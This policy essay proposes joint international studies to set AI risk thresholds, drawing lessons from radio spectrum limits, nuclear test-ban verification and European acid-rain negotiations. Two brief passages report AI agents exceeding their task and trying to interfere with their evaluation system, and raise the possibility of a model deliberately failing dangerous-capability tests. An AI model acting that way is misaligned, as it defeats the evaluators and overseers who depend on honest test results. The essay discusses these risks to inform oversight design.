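In their game-theory model, Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure partly on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. States could agree to use 15% in a joint study, as ITU members agreed on the density of base stations. But anyone can check the density by counting the stations once companies build them, while a forecast of catastrophe may stay untested until it is too late to correct.

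Radio limits also depend on judgement, including forecasts of networks that didn't exist yet. But the guesses about base stations changed the result by a factor of four to eight, and everyone agreed on how to calculate that effect, whereas experts have no agreed calculation for loss of control over AI.

A better reply is to study questions that experiments can answer. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests imagining a test that would persuade policymakers to act, then working backwards to a practical version. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help. In a safe version, participants might complete similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe. Smaller incidents can also provide evidence. Wagman describes one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents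 went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

States could also decide who loses out when evidence is missing. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal to make developers provide positive evidence of safety. Radio has a mild version of this rule, since whoever wants a change usually has to do the first study.

Without a law to calculate from, states can't calculate a risk threshold for loss of control, and probably can't for biological weapons. They could still jointly study what models can do, and cyberattacks, which are common enough to leave data.

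### Four years is too long

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for METR's tasks, which are largely about software. If that trend held, the growth over a study period would be:

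growth = 2^(months / 3.6)

| Length of study | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |
| Two years | 6.7 | about 100 times |
| One year | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| Six months | 1.7 | about 3 times |

The best public models reached a time horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026. If that grew tenfold each year, it would reach 270,000 hours in four years, or about 135 years of full-time work. This isn't a forecast, because the trend may not last and nobody has tests for tasks that long. Danger also may not grow in proportion to the time horizon. But even if the trend were much slower, a four-year study would end up describing models that hardly anyone still used. ITU studies are about a year old when a conference uses them, and at the tenfold rate, AI studies of that age would be out of date by a factor of ten.

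Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how quickly a limit can become relevant. About four months after the latest wording took effect, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed the threshold.

However, the ITU's cycle is slow mainly because thousands of people have to agree on a treaty. AI tests can be much faster than the final calculations for 24 GHz, which took nine months. Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack take days, so experts would spend most of an AI study agreeing on the method and checking the results. Once they had a method, they could repeat the study several times a year.

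Some parts of an agreement would also last longer than others. A limit of $1 billion a year in added harm doesn't become outdated when a new model appears, although the tests and estimates behind it do. States could put the harm limit in a treaty and let an expert group update the tests and estimates. They would need to agree on the timetable for updates at the start, because the EPFD dispute shows how hard it is to reopen a limit that some members like.

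Other treaties offer little guidance on this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. For an AI agreement, Finke suggests a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out when states could safely relax the limits.

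Finke also recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. About 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. At METR's rate, models' time horizons would slightly more than double in four months.

### Models built out of sight

Other countries can usually detect and locate a radio transmitter that causes interference, but a developer can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. This gives a rival government reason to doubt that developers are complying with any agreed limit.

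Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring a mutual pause would need. Suppose a leading country and a follower both stop improving their models, and the follower considers continuing in secret. Monitoring has to find the cheating often enough to make it a bad bet:

m ≥ ln[(V_cheat − V_race) / (V_pause − V_race)] / w

m is the average number of findings per month if one country cheats, and w is the number of months the other country has to respond. The V terms are the values of each outcome, which Gan sets at 3.2 for successful cheating, 1.0 for an open race and 2.5 for a mutual pause. With 12 months to respond, m is about 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of finding the cheating in time.

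Monitoring doesn't have to be close to perfect to remove the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If the other country wanted more protection, it would have to pay for more monitoring.

The time to respond to cheating also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months. Monitoring therefore has to intensify, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

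The payoffs and costs are illustrative, so the dates aren't predictions. The model assumes that even a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first. A government that cares only about who reaches that level first would have less reason to cheat than the calculation suggests.

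Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about secrecy between companies. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if companies reveal their internal models soon enough after building them. At high levels of risk, restraint can last no matter how long companies wait to reveal them.

Secret projects still need chips, which outsiders can try to track or withhold. Chip controls work best for training the largest models, and less well when someone has copied a model or when better algorithms let developers train one with fewer chips.

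States also keep some of their radio use secret. The ITU's constitution leaves them free to run military radio installations as they choose, although these should avoid harmful interference as far as possible. Engineers can still study how civilian services share a band, and states could similarly study known AI models without finding every hidden one. Secrecy therefore threatens compliance with a limit more than the study itself, though a study that misses the most capable models will underestimate the risk.

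### Evidence that belongs to companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could report the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

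Commercial secrecy also hampered the 24 GHz studies, when equipment makers didn't supply the measurements that governments had asked for. Unlike publishing measurements of a base station's leakage, though, publishing methods that make AI research faster could increase the risk that a study is meant to measure. Anthropic's explanation is therefore plausible, but it also suits the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more.

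Even a redacted assessment can be useful. Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed METR to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the full version, reached the verdict on Anthropic's threshold from the public report. At the time, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

This suggests a possible redesign in which assessors with access to a company's data publish the figures a study needs, with uncertainty ranges, but keep the supporting evidence private. Rivals couldn't check that evidence, so two or more assessors would have to examine it separately. Separate examination would be especially important because METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

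### Who speaks for the people at risk?

In the 24 GHz dispute, weather forecasters had their own engineers to challenge the mobile industry's figures. Most people who might suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack or pandemic have no comparable experts acting on their behalf. The governments' network for AI measurement has only ten members, and China isn't one of them.

Politics makes the gap harder to close. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that a White House official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Bilateral talks like those Brookings proposes might start sooner, but they would exclude nearly every country that bears the risk.

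Countries are unevenly represented in radio too. Kenya and South Africa complain that the ITU's reports have become too long for governments that can't follow every meeting. The economist Levin recorded an older complaint that coordinating satellites on a first-come, first-served basis put large costs on developing countries.

The ITU lets specialists in the affected service write its protection criterion, and the same practice could help with AI. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies employ people who know how much damage a cyberattack would do to them, and health agencies know how much disease their hospitals can handle. These specialists could propose how much harm is tolerable and question the developers' estimates. Countries without enough specialists would need money to hire them or to share them with neighbours. The practice is harder to apply to loss of control over AI, because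 no single industry would be the victim.

### Sharing out a resource

An operator that accepts the ITU's limits usually gets something in return. The leakage limits for 5G came with access to new frequencies, and a satellite operator that follows the rules gains rights that other users must respect. An AI developer that accepts a threshold gives up some freedom without necessarily getting anything in return.

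States could offer a similar bargain by agreeing, for example, that a developer whose model meets the common threshold may sell it in all their countries without repeating the safety tests in each. If they also divided the tolerable harm among developers, a first-come, first-served split would favour whoever was already ahead, as it does with satellites.

National rivalry makes the division more sensitive. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A rule that froze both countries' AI at its current level would keep China second. If both could advance to the same capability threshold, China could catch up, but the United States would lose its lead, which Finke puts at around seven months.

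## Has study before negotiation worked when parties could hide or cheat?

A government that tests a nuclear weapon underground may be able to disguise the explosion as an earthquake, much as an AI developer can train a model without telling anyone. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists tried to agree on how well outsiders could detect such tests before their diplomats negotiated a ban, but their agreement lasted only months. A later group of scientists worked on the same problem for 20 years and made more progress. European governments used a shared study to cut sulphur pollution, where cheating was harder and mattered less.

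### Geneva, 1958

From 1946 the United States insisted on a working system of control before any agreement on nuclear arms, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* recounts that President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks on a test ban until scientists had agreed on how to monitor it. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, objected that this was a way to delay a ban and that experts couldn't solve political problems, but in May 1958 he agreed to a meeting of experts.

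Khrushchev had a point about delay. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed Eisenhower and most of the American scientists for *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), list among the US motives a wish to ease public pressure so that the United States could carry out the tests it had planned for that summer.

Experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. This Conference of Experts agreed on four ways to detect an explosion: sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves. Underground tests were the hardest to police because at first they could be detected only by seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

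The experts relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. A station that first records a pull has therefore recorded an earthquake, provided the signal is strong enough to show the direction. The experts wanted at least five stations to receive a signal that strong.

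That requirement determined the size of the network. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an insider's account that the CIA released in 1993, Scoville reports that the Western side first wanted about 650 stations, enough to police explosions of one kiloton. The Soviet side proposed 100. The experts then raised the yield to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The West wanted 160 to 170 stations for that yield, and the Soviets wanted 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure shortly before the end of the talks.

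The final report recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, with about 30 specialists at each post. This network would identify at least 90% of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the 20 to 100 events of that size left unexplained each year.

Evidence did change minds in Geneva. Soviet scientists had calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the distances were much shorter. The Soviets accepted their findings with minor changes. They also agreed to foreign observers on some flights over their territory and to the principle of inspection.

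Scoville writes that many members of the US delegation arrived believing that the Soviets wanted a ban they could secretly break. But the Soviets kept pressing for a network that could detect very small explosions, which would have made little sense if they planned to cheat. Every Western representative Scoville spoke to about this had changed their view by the end. Scoville predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a ban before it risked being caught. Three years later, when it broke an informal pause in testing, it announced its decision the day before the first explosion.

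### How the agreement came apart

The day after the conference closed, in Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), the United States offered to negotiate a ban "on the basis of the experts' report". By the time the talks began on 31 October, the United States had new data that cast doubt on the report.

The experts' conclusions about underground explosions rested on a single American test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of 1957. In October 1958 the United States finished another series, Hardtack II, in which five underground explosions produced useful seismic signals. The signals were about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials heard on 30 December that the experts' conclusions about five-kiloton explosions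 were closer to the truth for explosions of about 20 kilotons. The network would still detect most explosions, but it would be harder to tell them from earthquakes.

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When seismologists from both sides met in November 1959, as Technical Working Group 2, each side fitted its own formula to the explosions. M is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

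American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge below that. For one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. This difference matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets' final estimate was 3,000, and the figure in the 1958 report was 10,000.

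Much of the gap came from decisions about which data to trust. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions and the readings from some stations they considered unreliable. They also complained that the American seismographs didn't meet the specifications agreed in 1958. The American chairman replied that no existing instrument did, including the Soviet ones.

The Americans had the better argument about the data, since the Soviet exclusions all favoured the conclusion their government wanted. But the Americans later revised their own estimates. Jacobson and Stein report that US scientists had expected 60 to 100 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. By 1962, a new US research programme had cut that estimate to between 10 and 15.

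A theory about how to cheat did further damage. Scientists at RAND, following a suggestion from Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban, had worked out that setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. This muffling, called decoupling, might make a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton one. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, defended the theory alongside one of its authors, who opposed a ban. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would not weaken the signal and might even strengthen it.

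Harold Brown, one of the American scientists, wrote in *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* that the Soviets had privately admitted that the theory was right. Brown also wanted the United States to resume testing, so his account is partisan, but the theory was correct. A scientist who took part in the debates recalls in *Forum on Physics & Society* that the practical question was how to dig a cavity more than a hundred metres across without anyone noticing. Brown thought making one big enough for a 75-kiloton explosion would take as little as two years and cost less than $20 million.

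Although the American scientists disagreed with one another about whether to ban tests at all, Barth found that all the scientists took positions on the technical questions that matched their nationality. This doesn't necessarily mean they were lying. Barth found nothing in the official records to show that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the evidence was uncertain enough for each side to interpret it the way it preferred.

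The Hardtack data alone need not have ended the agreement. In January 1959, a week after the officials' meeting, a panel of American scientists proposed repairing the network by adding unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions and putting about 100 seismometers at each control post instead of 10 (US State Department, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*). The panel did not consider decoupling, which would have been harder to deal with.

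The two sides could have studied such repairs together, but they had never agreed on how to revise the 1958 report. The Soviet chairman treated it as binding. Jacobson and Stein think the technical work was about as good as possible at the time. But they criticize the report for committing the United States to one network, which made it harder for diplomats to trade, for example, fewer inspections for more control posts.

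The negotiators eventually argued over the number of inspections. Schmalberger (1991), in *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, reports that by early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three a year and the United States wanted seven. That summer, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and underground tests continued. Better seismology might not have been enough to stop them, because, as his defence secretary Robert McNamara later explained, President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban.

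### Practising before the treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange and analyse seismic data. The Group had no power to negotiate a treaty, and it kept meeting whether or not the diplomats were making progress. According to a United Nations report on its work, experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan, presented national research to it under one of its mandates.

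The Group ran three worldwide trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, countries mainly exchanged measurements, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was. In the second, which the Group had agreed on in 1987, they also exchanged the full recordings, so seismologists in other countries could repeat the measurements. This dealt with one of the problems of 1959, when each side had distrusted the other's choice of readings.

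Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 (Johnson, 2009, *Unfinished Business*). Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, they were to take account of the Group's work. The third trial was running while they negotiated and gave them a working model for the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring system. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the concept of the whole verification system back to the Group.

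Ola Dahlman of Sweden, who chaired the Group from 1982 to 1996, went on to lead the international working group on verification for ten years, according to the Asan Institute.

Under the treaty, an international centre analyses the data, but governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The scientists therefore don't have to decide together whether a country has cheated. Having to do so would probably divide them, as it did in 1959.

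This preparation did not overcome the political obstacles. The Geneva conference required consensus and couldn't reach it, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The treaty has 178 ratifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. It still can't enter into force until eight more countries ratify it, including the United States.

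### Acid rain and critical loads

Sulphur dioxide from power stations and other sources causes acid rain, which can kill fish and trees in other countries. In 1985, European governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% each. According to Hordijk and Amann's *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (2007), the governments' first idea for the next agreement was a cut of 60% each.

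Equal cuts don't account for where the acid lands. This matters because soil formed from limestone neutralises acid, while soil formed from granite doesn't. Scientists therefore worked out a critical load for each area. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines this as the highest yearly deposition (acid reaching the ground) that is unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long term. A critical load limits the total acid from all sources, much as a protection criterion in radio limits the total interference.

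To connect critical loads to national emissions, negotiators used a computer model called RAINS. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, began building it in 1983. In simplified form, the model calculates:

deposition in an area = Σ (each country's emissions × the share that lands there)

The model can then search for the cheapest set of national cuts that meets a target for every area. Suppose that removing a tonne of sulphur costs €300 in country A and €200 in country B, but 30% of A's emissions fall on a group of sensitive lakes and only 10% of B's. Keeping one tonne out of the lakes costs €1,000 if A makes the cut and €2,000 if B does, so the model would assign larger cuts to A. If the lakes are in a third country, A pays for a benefit it doesn't receive. Hordijk and Amann write that, for reasons like this, negotiators took a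 long time to accept unequal cuts.

In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to compare several scenarios. One would cut the share of ecosystems receiving more than their critical load from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With what Hordijk and Amann call "minor alterations", this scenario became the basis of the sulphur protocol that 33 governments agreed in Oslo in 1994. It cost several billion euros a year less than equal cuts would have.

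Negotiators still had to bargain over how much damage to accept, since meeting every critical load would have required deeper cuts. They also gave countries different deadlines. The United Kingdom, for example, promised to cut its emissions to 50% below their 1980 level by 2000 and to 80% below it by 2010.

Hordijk and Amann give a plausible explanation of why governments trusted RAINS, though both led work on the model and so have reason to emphasise its influence. Scientific organisations in both East and West funded IIASA, and its researchers came from many countries. Governments would have been suspicious of a model built only by Swedes or Russians. IIASA also showed governments the data it used, went through the figures with each of them, and trained officials to run the model themselves.

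Governments could still have tried to mislead IIASA, for instance by exaggerating the cost of cuts to get an easier target. But scientists could check reported emissions against measurements of the pollution that fell downwind, and a government that cheated would have saved money without threatening anyone's survival.

Sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe fell by more than 60% in about 20 years. The protocol was not the only cause. Hordijk and Amann's figures show that changes in the energy supply also kept emissions down.

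### What the cases imply for AI

| | Conference of Experts | Group of Scientific Experts | RAINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the study | Delegations from rival governments | A standing group of government experts | An independent institute with staff from many countries |
| Could parties deceive? | Yes, with national security at stake | Yes, with national security at stake | To some extent, mostly to save money |
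| How new evidence came in | No agreed procedure | Repeated trials | Updated data and new runs of the model |
| How long agreement took | 8 weeks for the report, 5 years for a partial ban | 20 years for a treaty that is not yet in force | 11 years from the start of the model to the protocol |

An institute like IIASA, with staff from the United States, China and countries without leading AI developers, could maintain a shared model of the harm AI might do. The institute's independence would make the model easier to accept, but governments would also need a chance to have their own experts question the inputs, as they had in IIASA's bilateral reviews.

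The risk of deception is a reason to start with models that everyone knows about. Several laboratories can repeat a test on the same model, so they would probably catch a false result. A study of whether outsiders could detect secret training would be more like the talks of 1959, because governments would have reason to call detection easy or hard depending on whether they wanted a treaty.

Even a known model can seem less capable than it is if it deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, much as decoupling, or setting off an explosion in a large cavity, makes the explosion seem smaller. The Geneva experts had discussed ways to hide an explosion's radio signal, but the theory of the large cavity came too late for their report. A joint study should therefore estimate how hard each known form of evasion would be, and leave room to add others.

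New evidence would arrive much faster in AI than it did in nuclear testing, where it made the experts' report out of date within four months. Before a study starts, states should agree on who may submit new results, what conditions the tests must meet and how soon the other parties must respond. The US agencies had no such rules in the 24 GHz dispute. States could treat the method as settled and the numbers as provisional, roughly as negotiators did with RAINS. Sharing full transcripts of tests, where this is safe, would also help, for the same reason that the seismologists began to exchange recordings.

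The Group of Scientific Experts is the best evidence that a joint study can build working trust years before a treaty is possible. It began 18 years before diplomats had a mandate to negotiate a complete ban. When they got one, they could draw on a network that scientists had already tested and on people who had worked together for years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) similarly recommends that states build an incomplete verification system for AI early, with the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

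A single conference is less reliable than regular work on small questions, which gives scientists more chances to recover from a quarrel. Eight weeks in Geneva persuaded Western delegates that the Soviets probably didn't mean to cheat, but by December 1959 Brown was calling one of their presentations "extremely dishonest".

AI experts can't take 20 years, but their tests are quick enough that they may not need to. Khrushchev's worry about delay still applies to an AI study, though. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons throughout the summer of 1958 while its experts discussed how to police a ban, and AI developers could keep releasing more capable models for as long as a study lasted.

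## Who could commission such studies for AI, and how would a first round run?

At the ITU, one conference requests the studies and the next uses them. No institution does both for AI. An institution that commissioned them would need the standing to put a question to governments, members that include the United States and China, access to people who can test frontier models, and a date by which states will negotiate over the answer. As of December 2026, every candidate lacks at least one of these.

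| Candidate | Task | Members | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss the governance of civilian AI | All UN members | Meets for two days a year and sets no rules |
| UN scientific panel | Summarise existing research each year | 40 experts | Runs no tests and recommends no policy |
| Network for AI measurement | Develop shared testing practice | Nine countries and the EU | China is not a member |
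| OECD | Maintain AI principles and voluntary reporting | Mostly rich democracies | China is not a member |
| US–China talks | Possibly, warn each other of AI incidents | Two governments | No published agenda |
| G20 in 2027 | Agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Political promises only |

### The United Nations

The Global Dialogue comes closest to matching the ITU's membership. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries at the July 2026 meeting in Geneva and lists the next meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. It also lists the ITU as one of four bodies in the Dialogue's secretariat, so the Dialogue has ready access to people who know the radio process.

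The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), restricts the Dialogue and its scientific panel to non-military AI. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from any one country. They can set up working groups and consult outsiders, but their job is to summarise existing research without prescribing policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) itself calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic" and reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

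The Geneva meeting produced little agreement that a study of thresholds could build on. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office, gives the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
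- the need for cooperation, because nobody can govern AI alone

The co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Many governments' first priority for the meeting was capacity-building. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank it first, while most other groups put safety first. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars who read the delegations' statements thought universal access to AI was the theme most likely to lead to commitments. They found very little about which forum should deal with risks to peace and security. A joint study might therefore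 attract more countries if it also trained their experts and gave them access to test equipment.

The resolution does offer an opening in 2027. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments on priority areas for AI governance. The results will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. The co-chairs could propose measuring dangerous capabilities as one of those areas. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) already suggested a common framework for evaluating frontier AI, which the panel and regulators would help develop.

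US opposition is the main obstacle. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Earlier, a US official quoted by the Inquirer objected to how the UN chose the panel and said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Without American cooperation, a UN study could still test models that are on sale, but probably not unreleased models or ones with their safeguards switched off.

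### The institutes and the OECD

The network of government testing institutes has the expertise that the UN lacks. Some of its members also have access to unreleased models. CAISI, the US institute, signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

But the network works on methods, not policy. Even the American part of a study might be hard to organise. An executive order of 2 June created a separate, voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and left CAISI's parent agency with an advisory role. Tanner and colleagues say it isn't clear whether this scheme will connect to CAISI's tests. The 24 GHz dispute showed that a disagreement between US agencies can leave the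 country without a study to submit.

The OECD would be better at collecting data than at hosting the negotiation. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, its head, Mathias Cormann, regards transparency and incident reporting as the most important things to build now for frontier AI safety. The OECD already runs the voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries wrote for AI developers. It could use that framework to ask developers how many attackers get past their vetting. But the G7 leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in the texts they adopted in June 2026, so political interest in it may be fading.

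### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This is still only a proposal. On the day of the Chinese announcement, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is".

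Even so, an incident line could help the two governments agree on a threshold later. To use it, they would have to agree on which events are serious enough to report, which is a smaller version of the threshold problem. They would also build a shared record of what goes wrong. On 23 September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the UN Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

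At the same meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for systems that let states assess frontier models. Their companies hold much of the data a study would need, so a commissioner could ask them to support these proposals by sharing it. The companies also have a commercial interest in extensive testing requirements, which, as Roytburg points out, are easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

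There is some technical overlap between the United States and China. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, describes a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia that requires tests for extreme risks before release. But if the two governments talk only to each other, they can drop the subject whenever another dispute gets in the way. China is also building its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have joined, none of them a major Western democracy.

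### The Manchester Compact

The UK will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the country would use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
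- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

The third guardrail is the most relevant here, because experts can't check whether a developer is managing a risk well enough until someone defines "enough". The statement contains no threshold and no procedure for choosing one, but it includes a promise that AISI, the UK's testing institute, will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

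Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. China may doubt this because AISI has tested a Chinese model jointly with its American counterpart, Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain also has no AI law of its own to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first.

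Despite this, the G20 looks like the best available body to commission a first study. Both leading AI powers belong to it, along with India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The host has a capable testing institute, AISI, and the leaders' summit provides a deadline. But other governments may distrust AISI's standards if they are presented as a finished British product. European governments trusted the RAINS model of acid rain partly because they had reviewed its inputs themselves, so AISI would do better to publish a draft that leaves the contested choices open.

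### A small group or everyone?

A small group could work faster and still cover most frontier AI development. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel, and the two countries have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Ten delegations can settle a list of inputs in weeks, and governments share secrets more readily with a few partners. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) supports the UN process but concedes that the inclusiveness that gives the process legitimacy also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

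One argument for including every country is that they all bear the risk. A hospital in a country without an AI industry can still suffer an AI-assisted attack. Wide membership also makes a rule harder to escape. If some countries are left out, a developer could move to one of them, and anyone there could run a model with downloadable weights. Countries left out may suspect the group's motives. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

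The two arguments apply to different stages. Few countries have the laboratories and access to models needed to run the tests, but accepting a level of harm on other people's behalf requires their consent. A small group could therefore do the studies, provided that any state could send observers, see the inputs and comment on the draft. The group would then take its report to the Global Dialogue before the negotiation ended. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund, like the UN climate panel's, to pay for poorer countries to take part in the Dialogue. A similar fund could cover the study, since governments without staff to write comments would gain little from the right to comment.

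### An illustrative round

The round below is an illustration, not an existing proposal. Its single question is at what point a model is capable enough of carrying out cyberattacks on its own that independent experts should have to test it before release.

| Months | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | States agree on the mandate and the responsible group |
| 2–3 | The group chooses the inputs and freezes them |
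| 4–8 | At least three independent teams do studies |
| 9–10 | The group writes a report with a few methods, including no change |
| 11–12 | States negotiate |

The best models would exceed any plausible threshold, so the answer would matter most for models some way behind them, such as Kimi K3, and for the cheap models that come later.

**The mandate.** More governments would be interested in a broad question, such as which AI risks are intolerable, but they couldn't answer it in a year. A narrow question can look trivial, but it gives them a result to build on. The mandate should also state what the study is for, since ITU members in the EPFD dispute are still arguing over whether their studies may lead to new limits. Governments would stay away if they had to promise to adopt the result, so they could promise only to negotiate over it by a fixed date.

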